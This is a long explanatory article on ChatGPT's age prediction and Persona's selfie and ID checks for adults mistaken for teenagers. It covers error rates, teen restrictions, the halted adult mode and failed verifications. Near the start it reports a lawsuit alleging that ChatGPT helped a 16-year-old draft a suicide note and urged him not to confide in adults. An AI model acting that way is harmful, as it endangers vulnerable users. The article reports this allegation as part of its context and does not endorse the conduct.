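# Selfie and ID age checks through Persona for adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers

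## What is the Persona age check, and why does ChatGPT have one?

The Persona age check lets adults whom OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has mistaken for teenagers show that they are 18 or older. OpenAI estimates whether users are under 18 from the way they use their accounts, and it moves those it takes for minors into a restricted version of the chatbot. An adult who was moved by mistake can get the ordinary version back by giving a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both to Persona, an identity-verification company in San Francisco. If Persona confirms the person's age, OpenAI lifts the restrictions.

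An adult may use ChatGPT normally for months before being asked to verify their age. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, age estimates change over time, and a new one can move an account from the adult version to one with teen restrictions, even if the owner gave an adult date of birth at sign-up. The owner then gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify. Most people can ignore these and keep using the account with the teen restrictions, but some get a separate notice that requires verification. Adults who verify through Persona with a selfie or an ID get the adult version back, and OpenAI stops estimating their age.

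### From the lawsuits to the general rollout

OpenAI announced the system in September 2025, a few weeks after a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Southern California. He had died by suicide in April, and they sued the company in August. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*, they allege that ChatGPT helped him draft a suicide note and urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through. Around the time of the announcement, the Washington Post reported another lawsuit, over the death of a 13-year-old girl who had used a Character.AI chatbot.

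OpenAI did not mention these cases in either of the two posts it published on 16 September. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued instead from three principles that conflict: the privacy of users, the freedom of adults to use the tool as they want, and the protection of teenagers. For teenagers, he put safety above the other two. OpenAI would therefore have to tell teenagers from adults, and it would apply the under-18 version when in doubt. In some cases or countries it might also ask for an ID, which Altman called "a privacy compromise for adults" but "a worthy tradeoff". In the companion post, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even the most advanced systems will sometimes struggle to predict age, and promised adults ways to prove theirs.

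The rule for doubtful cases matters more to adults than anything else in the two posts. Any system that sends every uncertain account to the teen version will put some adults there, however good it is, so adults need a way to get out of it, which the Persona check provides. OpenAI promised them one from the start, though it did not yet name Persona.

OpenAI's stated reasons are consistent with one another, but the company also faced growing legal exposure. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counted seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. By March 2026, at least eight suits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and OpenAI listed them among the top risks to its business in a document for investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In July 2025, YouTube had already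 announced a similar method for estimating users' ages.

Reports of Persona checks began to accumulate in November. On November 24, the technology news site PiunikaWeb gathered complaints from Reddit and X, where free and paying users described emails telling them that ChatGPT took them for minors. To correct this, they had to upload a government ID and take a selfie. One subscriber asked why their credit card payments had not been enough to prove their age. Another replied to the email that their Google account was more than 18 years old, and OpenAI changed their age manually without asking for an ID. These posts show that the checks had begun and that paying adults were among the people flagged, but not how many were affected.

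The general rollout to ChatGPT's consumer plans followed on 20 January 2026, when the chatbot had 800 million weekly users, according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), named Persona and promised adults a quick way to restore full access with a selfie. It did not mention the ID that users had to show in November. The current help page mentions ID again and says that what Persona asks for depends on the user's country.

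OpenAI left the European Union out of the initial launch of age prediction, saying that regional requirements would delay it there by some weeks. The delay seems to have been longer. In *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, a policy paper from after the launch elsewhere, OpenAI still said only that the model would come to the EU "soon". The Persona check has since reached at least one member state, Italy. OpenAI's help page has separate instructions for users there, whom Persona may ask for both a selfie and an ID.

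On 18 August 2026 OpenAI named the restricted version ChatGPT for Teens and added a good deal of new content to it. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives this version to people who state an age between 13 and 17 and to people its system estimates to be under 18. MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026) reported that it covers free and paid personal plans worldwide, with full availability in Australia due on 8 September. OpenAI expected to complete the rollout within two weeks, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

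### What a flagged adult loses, and what stays

The core of the teen experience is a filter on content. On its help page OpenAI gives four examples of what ChatGPT may reduce:

- graphic violence or gore
- viral challenges that could push people towards risky or harmful behaviour
- roleplay of a sexual, romantic or violent kind
- material that shames people for their bodies or encourages harmful diets and extreme ideals of beauty

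The January list also included depictions of self-harm. The help page's examples do not include them, but in August OpenAI still listed self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities among the areas where it applies special protections.

Altman wrote in his post that ChatGPT should help an adult write a short story that depicts a suicide, but should decline to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting". An adult novelist whom the system takes for a 16-year-old therefore loses that help. The novelist also loses access to flirtatious talk, which is available on request only to adults.

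Since August the restricted version has also behaved differently in conversation. ChatGPT should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. In remarks that Constantin quotes, Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said it should not call itself a friend either. It also gives more frequent reminders to take a break. When it detects what looks like an attempt to shortcut a homework assignment, it can steer the user towards Study Mode, which offers guiding questions and small steps instead of the answer. OpenAI built this for schoolchildren, but a 20-year-old undergraduate or a nurse on an evening course could well trigger it too, and may find it a greater daily nuisance than the filter on gore.

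Under Altman's September 2025 plan, OpenAI would also try to reach the parents of an under-18 user who had suicidal thoughts. If it couldn't reach them, it would contact the authorities in a case of imminent harm. The rule depends on whether OpenAI believes a user is under 18, so it could in principle apply to a wrongly flagged adult. The August announcement describes safety notifications to parents who have linked their account to their child's, and few adults will have such a link.

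The account remains active, and its owner can still use it to ask questions, write and learn. OpenAI mentions "some feature limits" on its help page but doesn't list them there. It shows no advertisements in teen accounts, which some adults may prefer. Someone who uses ChatGPT for recipes and spreadsheets might reasonably decide that removing the limits isn't worth taking a selfie.

### The adult mode that has not arrived

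Adults would have more reason to verify their age if doing so gave them access to something new. In October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations, and would therefore allow such conversations for adults. The press called this plan "adult mode". OpenAI first scheduled it for December 2025. That month Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, moved the expected date to the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 the company put the project on hold without setting a new date.

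The Next Web, citing the Financial Times, gave several reasons for the halt of "Adult Mode". Engineers had trouble getting explicit material from models that OpenAI had built to avoid it, and when they trained models on sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors saw little to gain and a large risk to the company's reputation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan, and one warned of a "sexy suicide coach".

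The age system was also a problem because, according to The Decoder, it mistook roughly 12 per cent of minors for adults. OpenAI can let fewer minors through by requiring stronger evidence of adulthood before it gives an account the adult version, but with the same signals, it would also mistake more adults for minors and send them to Persona.

Android Authority reported in March that OpenAI wants to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before it decides. By early September the mode had no launch date and ChatGPT still limited erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). So an adult who verifies today regains only the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

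If the mode did appear, the value of verification would depend on who had to verify, and press reports differed on that. The Star described Altman's idea as mature content for users who verify their age. If that is right, every adult who wanted the mode would have to pass the Persona check or something like it, flagged or not. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI meant to rely on its own age estimate instead of hard identity checks. In that case, only adults mistaken for teenagers would need to prove their age, though they would have more reason to do so than they have now.

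### Four ways of establishing age

"Age assurance" means any method of finding out a user's age, or whether the user is over a set age. ChatGPT's system combines four methods, and OpenAI and Persona divide the work.

| Method | What it relies on | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated birthday | The date of birth that the user types in | OpenAI |
| Age prediction | Signals from the account, such as its age, the hours of use and general topics of conversation | OpenAI |
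| Facial age estimation | An image of the face, from which software guesses an age without needing to know who the person is | Persona |
| ID check | The date of birth on a government document, plus a comparison of its photo with a live selfie | Persona |

A 15-year-old can type in any birth year, so OpenAI added age prediction as a further check. It runs in the background without asking the user for anything. Users go through Persona only when they want to correct the result or when OpenAI requires a check. The Persona methods demand more of the user, but they provide stronger evidence of age than how someone uses ChatGPT. Facial age estimation is still a guess, and only the ID check produces an actual date of birth from an official source.

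The terms "selfie" and "age prediction" cause confusion because each is used in two ways. Persona can use a selfie alone to estimate age, or compare it with an ID to check that the document belongs to the person holding the phone. OpenAI writes that it receives "your date of birth or an age prediction" from Persona. That prediction is presumably Persona's estimate from the person's face, which is separate from OpenAI's own age prediction, made without a face or a document.

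### Who Persona is

Persona sells identity and age checks to other businesses, which send their users to it rather than examine faces and documents themselves. Rick Song and Charles Yeh, former flatmates, founded the company in 2018. Song had worked on identity fraud at the payments company Square, and Yeh had been an engineer at Dropbox. Vorkul (2026), in *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst*, a profile for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported that Persona had more than 4,000 corporate clients. They include Etsy, LinkedIn, Reddit, Roblox and, more recently, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Persona's total number of verifications passed one billion in 2025.

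OpenAI was probably familiar with Persona well before it needed age checks. *Announcing Persona's $200M Series D* (Song, 2025) listed OpenAI as a customer in April 2025, five months before Altman's announcement, and mentioned controlling developers' access to AI models as one use of the product. The funding round valued Persona at $2 billion, according to Biometric Update's *Persona reaches $2 billion valuation with new investment round*. The venture firms Founders Fund and Ribbit Capital led it, and earlier backers such as Index Ventures and Coatue also invested.

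Founders Fund has drawn the most comment because it is the firm of Peter Thiel, who also co-founded the data-analytics company Palantir. *Roblox, Reddit and Discord users compelled to use biometric ID system*, a press release from the British digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group, emphasised the connection in February 2026, the same month Persona's code was exposed. It noted that Founders Fund had led the previous round too, worth $150 million, and that Palantir has supplied data tools to the US immigration enforcement agency. An investor's other holdings are weak evidence of what Persona does with a selfie, and Persona's retention terms, contracts and software are better evidence.

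## Why are some adults flagged as teens, and how many?

OpenAI treats some adults as teenagers because it judges age from habits that the two groups share, and because it gives the teen experience to users whose age it is unsure of. It has published no error rate for adults, so nobody outside the company knows how many are affected. Most of the figures in the press are for minors mistaken for adults.

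### What the model goes by

OpenAI has named five kinds of evidence. Its January announcement listed four, which were how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the age the user stated. Its current help page omits stated age from the examples and adds the general topics a user talks about. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* classed this as age inference, meaning a guess from behaviour.

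OpenAI has not explained how much weight it gives each signal, or which topics and hours it treats as signs of youth, so any explanation of why a particular adult was flagged as a teen is partly inference.

Topics are the most obvious case, since a teacher planning a lesson, a parent stuck on a child's algebra and a 19-year-old in the first year of university all ask about schoolwork. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) gives some idea of how well chatbots can guess age from topics alone. Its researchers typed prompts typical of different ages into five chatbots, including ChatGPT, and asked each to guess the user's age. The adult prompts included requests for help with a salary negotiation and for quick dinners for a family of four. The teenage prompts included questions about a high-school computer science exam and about getting onto the school soccer team. After one prompt, the chatbots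 identified adults correctly 79 per cent of the time and teenagers 78 per cent. When the researchers entered ten such prompts in one conversation and asked for a guess after each, the figures rose to 99 and 87 per cent.

Real adults are probably harder to identify than these results suggest, because the researchers picked each prompt to suit its age group, and few people keep to the topics expected of their age. The results also don't give an error rate for OpenAI's age prediction, which is a separate system that can use other signals. Even for the chatbots, the 21 per cent of misses includes refusals to guess, so it isn't the share of adults taken for teenagers. But the improvement from 79 to 99 per cent suggests that a longer history helps adults, and that those with new or little-used accounts are at more risk of being taken for teenagers.

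The hours of use are weaker evidence. Teenagers may use ChatGPT mostly in the evening because they are in school for much of the day, but so do many adults whose employers block it or who only use it at home. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggested that late-night use might make adults more likely to be flagged, but this was the reporter's interpretation and OpenAI has not confirmed it. "Usage patterns" is even vaguer. If it includes a rise in use during term and a drop in the holidays, university students and teachers will show the same pattern as schoolchildren.

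Even the oldest ChatGPT accounts don't prove that their owners are adults. ChatGPT became available in November 2022, so its first users have had accounts for about four years, and someone who joined at 13 could still be 17. A new account gives OpenAI almost no information about its owner, as a reader pointed out in a comment under Biometric Update's article. Adults have offered payment and the age of a linked Google account as proof of their age, but OpenAI does not name either among its signals.

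An adult who mistyped their birth year, or entered a false one for privacy, may have told OpenAI that they were 15. The account then goes straight into the teen experience because of the stated age, not the model's prediction. An adult who gave their real birthday can still be flagged.

Some accounts also have more than one user. If a father lets his teenage daughter do her homework on his account, the signals may correctly point to a teenager, but the resulting restrictions also apply to him.

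### Two rules that catch more adults

OpenAI explained in January that when it is unsure of a user's age or lacks information, it gives them the safer version of ChatGPT instead of treating them as an adult.

Suppose the model rates an account as 70 per cent likely to belong to an adult. If OpenAI goes with the more likely answer, the owner gets the adult version. If it requires 80 per cent before treating anyone as an adult, the same person gets the teen experience, even though the model rates them as probably an adult. OpenAI has not said what threshold it uses, or confirmed that it uses a single score like this.

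The other rule is that a new estimate can override both a stated birthday and an earlier result. An adult who was classed as an adult in January can therefore be flagged as a teen in June. They may have since enrolled on a course or started helping a child revise for exams.

The more often the system estimates an adult's age, the more likely it is to wrongly flag them at least once. If a hypothetical model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of adults each time it ran, and it ran monthly with each result independent of the last, it would flag about 11 per cent of adults at least once in a year. In practice, the share would be lower, because an account that looks adult one month will usually look adult the next. OpenAI has not disclosed how often it updates its estimates.

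Once adults verify their age through Persona, ChatGPT stops predicting it. But according to OpenAI, the option to verify does not appear in the age settings of accounts already identified as 18 or older, so many adults can't verify until ChatGPT has wrongly flagged them as teens.

OpenAI can also correct a mistake without a selfie or an ID. If it later estimates that a flagged user is 18 or older, it moves the account out of the teen experience. The same should happen when a real teenager turns 18, but OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes these automatic moves as still "gradually rolling out to eligible accounts". Until the change reaches their accounts, some correctly identified teenagers will still be treated as teens after they turn 18.

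### What flagged adults have reported

The evidence from users is anecdotal. PiunikaWeb collected complaints in November 2025, and more followed. After the general rollout in January, TechRadar reported that "more than a few" adult subscribers had ended up in the teen experience, but it gave no number. It said the problem had persisted since OpenAI began testing the feature a couple of months earlier, and that YouTube's and Instagram's age estimation tools had drawn similar complaints.

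Such reports are poor evidence of how often the mistake happens. People who were wrongly restricted have more reason to post than the millions whom OpenAI placed correctly. Nobody checked the ages of those who posted, either, and a 16-year-old who wants the adult version back has a reason to pose as a wrongly restricted adult.

Some of the anger comes from people who may never have been flagged. TechRadar quoted a Reddit user who promised to cancel their subscription and delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. This shows how some users feel about selfie checks, but it can't be counted as a misclassification.

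### What the error figures measure

The most common figure is that the system took 12 per cent of minors for adults, which is easy to misread as the share of adults flagged as teenagers. It comes from a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026 and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, describes the system "at one point". Engadget and The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* both cite it alongside a figure of roughly 100 million under-age users a week, which would mean about 12 million minors in the adult version.

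A second figure, "over 10 per cent", is less clear because Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) described it as an error rate in predicting users' ages without giving the direction. Axios and Business Today (2026) both mentioned it in connection with minors reaching erotic content, so it is probably the same kind of error as the 12 per cent, and perhaps the same number rounded down. It does not show that ChatGPT flags one adult in ten.

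OpenAI responded to these reports by saying that its system performs in line with industry standards and is improving, and that no such system is foolproof. The company did not name a standard or give a figure of its own in the responses described by Engadget and Business Today.

The best outside test also looked for missed teenagers. In September 2026 testers for Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, used several ChatGPT accounts registered to 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents. According to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats over seven days, during and after school hours. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework. None of the accounts moved to the teen experience, even after the testers stated that they were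 13. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) quotes a reply in which the chatbot used the stated age: "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing."

This result seems inconsistent with a strict reading of OpenAI's rule for doubtful cases. The accounts had little history and every topic suggested a child, yet OpenAI kept treating their owners as adults. Perhaps the model gives a stated adult birthday a lot of weight at first, or needs more than a week of activity to revise its estimate. Either explanation would be mildly reassuring for adults, since a few evenings of homework questions would probably not get them flagged. But the test covered a handful of accounts in the San Francisco Bay Area for one week, and it was not designed to measure how often real adults are placed in the teen experience.

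If the signals are poor, a system that misses so many teenagers can also wrongly flag many adults.

There is still no published figure for the share of adults whom the system flags as teenagers. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Robbie Torney, who leads AI assessments at Common Sense Media, complained in August 2026 that OpenAI had released neither this false-positive rate nor the false-negative rate, the share of teenagers whom the system misses. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens that month, OpenAI promised to "measure and publish what we are learning". The evaluations it has begun to release test how its models handle subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders with under-18s, not whether it identifies under-18s correctly.

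### Why a small error rate still catches many adults

An invented example illustrates the missing number. Suppose that out of 1,000 accounts, 100 belong to teenagers and 900 to adults. The model correctly flags 90 of the teenagers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults, which is 45 people. A third of the 135 flagged accounts therefore belong to adults.

The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the error rate for adults.

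| Share of adults wrongly flagged | Adults flagged, out of 900 | Teens flagged, out of 100 | Adults as a share of all flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 9% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 33% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, a flag is as likely to be wrong as right, even though the model classifies nine adults in ten correctly. This is because there are nine times as many adults as teenagers, so a small share of the adults can equal nearly all of the teenagers in number. The blog Educated Guesswork explains the two kinds of error with an imagined pregnancy test, given to 1,000 people who are pregnant and 1,000 who are not. That test also has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and misses a fifth of the pregnancies, yet only 50 of its 850 positive results, or about 6 per cent, are wrong. The result differs from the ChatGPT example almost entirely because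 the two groups are the same size.

The made-up figure of one teenager in ten users may be close to the truth. Common Sense Media reports that OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, and the Wall Street Journal put the number of minors at around 100 million. If about 900 million users are adults, each percentage point of adults misclassified as teens puts 9 million people in the teen experience. Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent, which would be remarkably low for a guess based on chat topics and hours of use, would affect 900,000 adults. These totals are rough and probably somewhat high, because age prediction covers consumer plans and not everyone who uses ChatGPT has one.

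An average error rate would also hide which adults are most often mistaken for teenagers. Young adults have the most in common with teenagers, so they are probably wrongly flagged more often than older adults. Suppose that 90 of the 900 adults in the example are between 18 and 20, and that all 45 errors fall on them. The overall error rate is still 5 per cent, but half of the youngest adults have lost the adult version and no older adult has. The real split is surely less extreme, but judging how the system treats a 19-year-old student would require error rates by age, which OpenAI has not published either.

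## What happens when an adult verifies, and what if the check fails?

Suppose a 26-year-old nurse is taking an evening course, and ChatGPT mistakes her for a teenager. She gets the email and the prompt, and decides to verify her age. OpenAI's help pages describe the start and end of this process but give little detail about what Persona's software does in between. Persona's documentation covers more, but each client sets up the product differently, so details that come only from Persona may not apply to ChatGPT.

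### From the email to Persona

The nurse can follow the prompt or find the check herself. On the web or in the iPhone or Android app, she opens Settings, selects Account and looks at Age. There she sees whether OpenAI treats her as under 18 or 18 or older, but she can't edit her date of birth. If she is eligible, she also sees a "Verify age" option, which takes her to Persona.

Seeing "Verify age" in the mobile app is weak evidence that an adult can use it. In late November 2026, OpenAI warned that a fault in its mobile apps was showing the option even to people who couldn't use it. To find out for certain, she can sign in through a web browser and open the age verification page. If Persona's process starts, her account is eligible.

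She also needs a camera, but she can use another device if her computer doesn't have one. Persona's clients can let people move from a computer to a phone with a QR code or an emailed link, according to Persona's *Selfie Verification configurations*. By default, the link lasts an hour and an unfinished check expires after 24 hours, but clients can change both limits, according to Persona's *The Inquiry Lifecycle Model*. OpenAI hasn't published its settings.

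### What the software does with a selfie

OpenAI describes the live selfie only as a real-time photo of the user's face. Persona says its general product first checks whether the picture is usable by measuring lighting, blur and the size of the face, and shows on-screen instructions if the user needs to move or find better light. Persona's *Selfie Verifications* also describes checks that the person is facing the camera and that nothing, such as glasses or hair, hides the face.

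Persona's clients choose whether it takes one picture from the front or three, with the user looking left, ahead and right. Three pictures make fraud harder but require more effort from the user. OpenAI hasn't said which it chose. TechRadar described a "selfie video" in early 2026, which may be how the three-picture version looks to the user.

Next, the liveness check looks for signs that the camera is filming a printed photo, a recording or a computer-generated face instead of a person. Some fraudsters bypass the camera and feed a fake video directly into the software, which is known as an injection attack. Persona's release notes list several updates against such attacks and deepfakes. A pass means only that a real person seems to be present, so a 15-year-old can pass as easily as the nurse.

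If the selfie is for checking age, Persona's servers then estimate the person's age using a neural network, which is software that has learned from a large number of example faces. Persona then applies the client's rules for which estimates pass and what happens to people who fall short. These rules can vary by country.

If OpenAI had set the pass mark at 21, for example, the nurse would pass with an estimate of 24, but a 19-year-old classmate with an accurate estimate would fail, even though she is also an adult. OpenAI hasn't published its pass mark, which matters a lot to users around her age because face-based estimates are often a year or two off.

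### What it does with a document

For an ID check, the user uploads a photo of the document. Persona's software reads the details printed on it and automatically checks whether it is genuine. According to *Government ID Verification*, by Persona, the company's clients decide which countries and types of ID to accept, whether to ask for the back as well as the front, and which checks a document must pass.

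A document can fail some checks without being rejected. Persona's *What are Verification Checks?* gives the example of a user whose ID failed three checks on the first attempt. The client required only one of them, the check that the ID had not expired. It had expired in September 2023, so the user had to try again. The failed barcode check would not have stopped the user, because Persona had never asked for the back of the card.

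Persona compares the selfie with the photo on the ID, since a teenager could submit an older sister's genuine licence. OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT's check includes this comparison. The comparison can go wrong when the ID photo is poor. Persona's release notes mention an update to "reduce false rejections caused by low quality ID portraits", so earlier versions evidently turned away some people using their own ID.

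Persona's general product can also check for a mismatch between how old a person looks and the age on their ID. This could catch a teenager using a borrowed ID, but it might also flag adults who look young. OpenAI hasn't said whether it uses this feature.

OpenAI gives these examples of documents that Persona commonly accepts for ChatGPT:

- passport
- driver's licence, or state or provincial ID
- national ID card
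- residency permit
- employment authorisation card

The options depend on the country, and users see them during the check. The ID must be valid, easy to read, and show the holder's full name, date of birth and a clear photo. Users may cover ID numbers, such as a Social Security number, before they upload the picture. OpenAI doesn't say whether Persona also asks for the back of the card, where the barcode on an American driver's licence also contains the licence number.

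Persona's software can read many more documents than these. In its technical documentation, Persona lists 27 classes of ID, including consular IDs, Indian tax cards, Canadian tribal IDs and voter cards. OpenAI hasn't said which of them it allows, so someone with only a consular ID has to start the check to find out.

### A selfie, or a selfie and an ID?

Early reports differed on what flagged adults had to provide. PiunikaWeb mentioned both an ID and a selfie in November 2025, but Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) mentioned only a selfie. By August, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* described a selfie, an ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI's help page now lists the same options.

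All of these reports can be right. Where a selfie is enough, Persona estimates the user's age from it. Where Persona asks for an ID, the user normally also provides a selfie, which Persona compares with the ID photo. PiunikaWeb didn't say which countries the users in its report came from. OpenAI was also still testing the system at the time and may have changed the requirements before the general rollout.

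Two users may also have different experiences because one selfie gives a clearer result than the other. Persona's *Verifying Age* advises clients to start with a selfie and ask for an ID only if the result is unclear, for example when the software estimates that someone is 18.1 and the minimum age is 18. Under that arrangement, the nurse might pass with a selfie while her 19-year-old classmate in the same country has to show her passport. OpenAI mentions only the user's country as a reason for the difference and hasn't confirmed that it follows Persona's advice. It would still be sensible to have an ID ready before starting.

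### What success changes

After the check, Persona sends the result to OpenAI. The result can include a date of birth or an age prediction, but not the selfie or the ID, although TechRadar described it in early 2026 as a simple yes or no.

If Persona confirms that the nurse is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen restrictions, though this may take a short time. It also stops running age prediction on her account, which is probably the most lasting benefit. OpenAI promises this exemption only to people who verify, so an adult whose restrictions are lifted because of a new age estimate could be flagged again.

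After she verifies, she may also start to see advertisements if she uses the Free tier or the cheaper Go subscription, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. In the United States, adults can also connect their Apple Health data and supported medical records to ChatGPT. If she liked having less violent or sexual material, she can turn on "Reduce sensitive content" in her settings. This restores some of the teen version's safeguards, but OpenAI says it doesn't restore all of them.

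OpenAI may also keep the restrictions, or put them back, if the check indicates that an account belongs in the teen experience. It doesn't explain what happens to a 19-year-old whose selfie makes her look 17. She ought to be able to show an ID instead, but OpenAI removes the "Verify age" option from accounts whose age it has already verified, and it hasn't said whether a selfie estimate of under 18 counts as verified.

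### When the check fails

Some checks end without any result. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* covers three such problems.

| What the user sees | Likely cause | What OpenAI advises |
|---|---|---|
| A message that ends "Please try again later" | The user cancelled before finishing | Follow the instructions and try again |
| A message that ends "Please contact support" | The user has reached the limit on failed attempts | Contact OpenAI's support team |
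| The verification screen closes in the Android app | OpenAI gives no cause | Update ChatGPT and the browser, allow camera access, then try in a web browser |

The page didn't include the Android advice in October 2026, but OpenAI had added it by early December. The Android fault is separate from the one that shows "Verify age" to people who can't use it, although an Android user could run into both.

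The limit on attempts is the more serious problem, because the user can't fix it without help. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it allows. According to Persona's *I see a "Too many attempts" message*, each client sets its own limit to stop people from submitting slightly different versions of a fake ID until one gets through. Persona says the limit sometimes blocks honest users, such as someone with "a worn ID and a dim kitchen". Opening the link in a new tab doesn't reset the count, and waiting often doesn't either.

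It therefore makes sense to prepare before the first attempt. Persona recommends good light, a clean lens and a matt surface under the document. The University of Michigan uses Persona for account recovery, and its *Succeeding with Persona ID Verification* (2025) tells users to lay the ID flat against a contrasting background and turn their head slowly during the selfie. They also need to have the physical card with them.

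A failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean that Persona suspects fraud. Its software separates checks for fraud from checks for problems with the submission, such as a poor-quality picture, according to Persona's *Understanding Selfie Verification results*. Persona's client can see which checks failed, but users can't learn from the two messages OpenAI describes whether the problem was the lighting, the document or the estimate of their age.

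Once users have run out of attempts, only OpenAI can help them. Persona states in *For people verifying their identity* that it "cannot approve, re-run, or override" a client's decision, and it sends people back to the business that asked for the check. Users should tell OpenAI's support team which step failed and what message they saw, and ask for another attempt.

Support staff may be able to correct a user's age without an ID. OpenAI did this for one user in November 2025, after a reply that cited an old Google account. But this is one report from the early days of the system, and OpenAI doesn't list this option on its help pages.

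Most flagged adults who fail the check stay in the teen experience. But where OpenAI requires a check, it may restrict access to ChatGPT until the user completes one. In Italy, where the check is compulsory, users who miss the deadline can lose access to their accounts until they verify through another company, Stripe. Adults who do this still have to go through Persona if they want the teen restrictions removed.

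### Who can still use the check

When OpenAI launched age prediction in January 2026, it said misclassified adults would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. In late November, its help page on age prediction began with the sentence "Age verification availability varies by account."

In September, on its page for users who turn 18, OpenAI said that people still waiting to be moved automatically to the adult version could verify their age "at any time". By November, it had removed that line and added that not every account has a "Verify age" option.

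Part of this is harmless because accounts that already have the adult version need no correction. OpenAI still says that adults can verify at any time if a new age estimate moved them from the adult version to the teen one. The nurse is in this group, so she should still be able to verify unless a technical fault prevents it.

OpenAI tells other adults to check whether their settings include the option to verify their age. These adults could include someone whose new account went straight into the teen experience, someone who entered the wrong birth year at sign-up, and someone who has just turned 18. Many of them may well have the option, but OpenAI no longer guarantees it. It hasn't explained why availability varies or how many misclassified adults have no way to verify.

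OpenAI has also not published anything showing whether the check is fast and simple for those who can use it, such as how long it usually takes or how many people pass on the first attempt.

### Adults who can't or won't verify

Adults may never need a document if a selfie is enough, but anyone Persona asks for an ID can't complete the check without a valid one. In the United States, that could affect people who have no government photo ID of any kind. The University of Maryland's Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement estimated from a survey about voter ID that there are about 2.6 million of them, or roughly 1 per cent of adult citizens.

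The survey suits this purpose because its team made a particular effort to reach people who struggle to get ID. The polling firm SSRS questioned 2,386 US citizens aged 18 and over, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute whose researchers worked on the survey. Part of the sample came from prepaid mobile phones, and the team included extra young, Black, Hispanic and low-income respondents. But so few people lack any photo ID that the estimate probably rests on a few dozen answers.

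The number without an ID that would work for ChatGPT is probably higher, because the ID must also be valid. In the same survey, 20.76 million Americans of voting age had no current driver's licence, according to the University of Maryland's *New Voter ID Laws May Stop Millions From Participating in 2024 Election*. Many of them will have a passport or a state ID card, so the number of adult citizens with no valid photo ID must be between the two figures. Only some of them use ChatGPT, and far fewer will be flagged.

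Young adults are probably the adults whom ChatGPT most often mistakes for teenagers. A selfie is less likely to confirm adulthood for them than for a 40-year-old, so they are more likely to need an ID. But they were also among the groups most likely to lack a current photo ID.

OpenAI says that people who can't take a selfie can use a government ID instead. But it also says that Persona compares the ID photo with a selfie, and it doesn't explain how the ID check works without one. This alternative may not help in countries where Persona asks for both a selfie and an ID.

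Persona also sells age checks that need neither a selfie nor an ID and instead use a credit card, a mobile operator's records or a credit bureau's data. The credit card check would suit the subscriber who asked why card payments weren't proof enough. OpenAI doesn't mention any of these checks on its help pages as an option for flagged adults.

Adults who refuse to send Persona anything can keep using ChatGPT with the teen restrictions, unless OpenAI has told them they must verify. OpenAI may later estimate that they are adults, but they can't know when. They can also email OpenAI's privacy team to object to the use of their data for age prediction, but OpenAI doesn't say on its help page what effect an objection would have.

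Some paying subscribers said on Reddit that they would rather cancel and move to Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Moving to Claude wouldn't necessarily let them avoid Persona, since Anthropic is also a client.

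## How accurate is a selfie at telling whether someone is 18?

A selfie can usually show that a 30-year-old is an adult, but often can't do the same for a 20-year-old. The best evidence on Persona comes from the Australian government's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which used a pass mark of exactly 18. The trial's *Age Estimation Test Report* (2025) shows that Persona's software turned away three in ten adults aged 18 to 20 but nobody aged 25 or over, and let through about half of the 17-year-olds.

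### How software learns to guess an age

Developers train facial age estimation software on photos of people whose ages they already know. The software guesses the age of the person in each photo, compares the guess with the known age, and adjusts itself slightly to reduce the error. Over many repetitions, it learns which facial patterns tend to go with which ages, without anyone writing rules about wrinkles or jaw shape.

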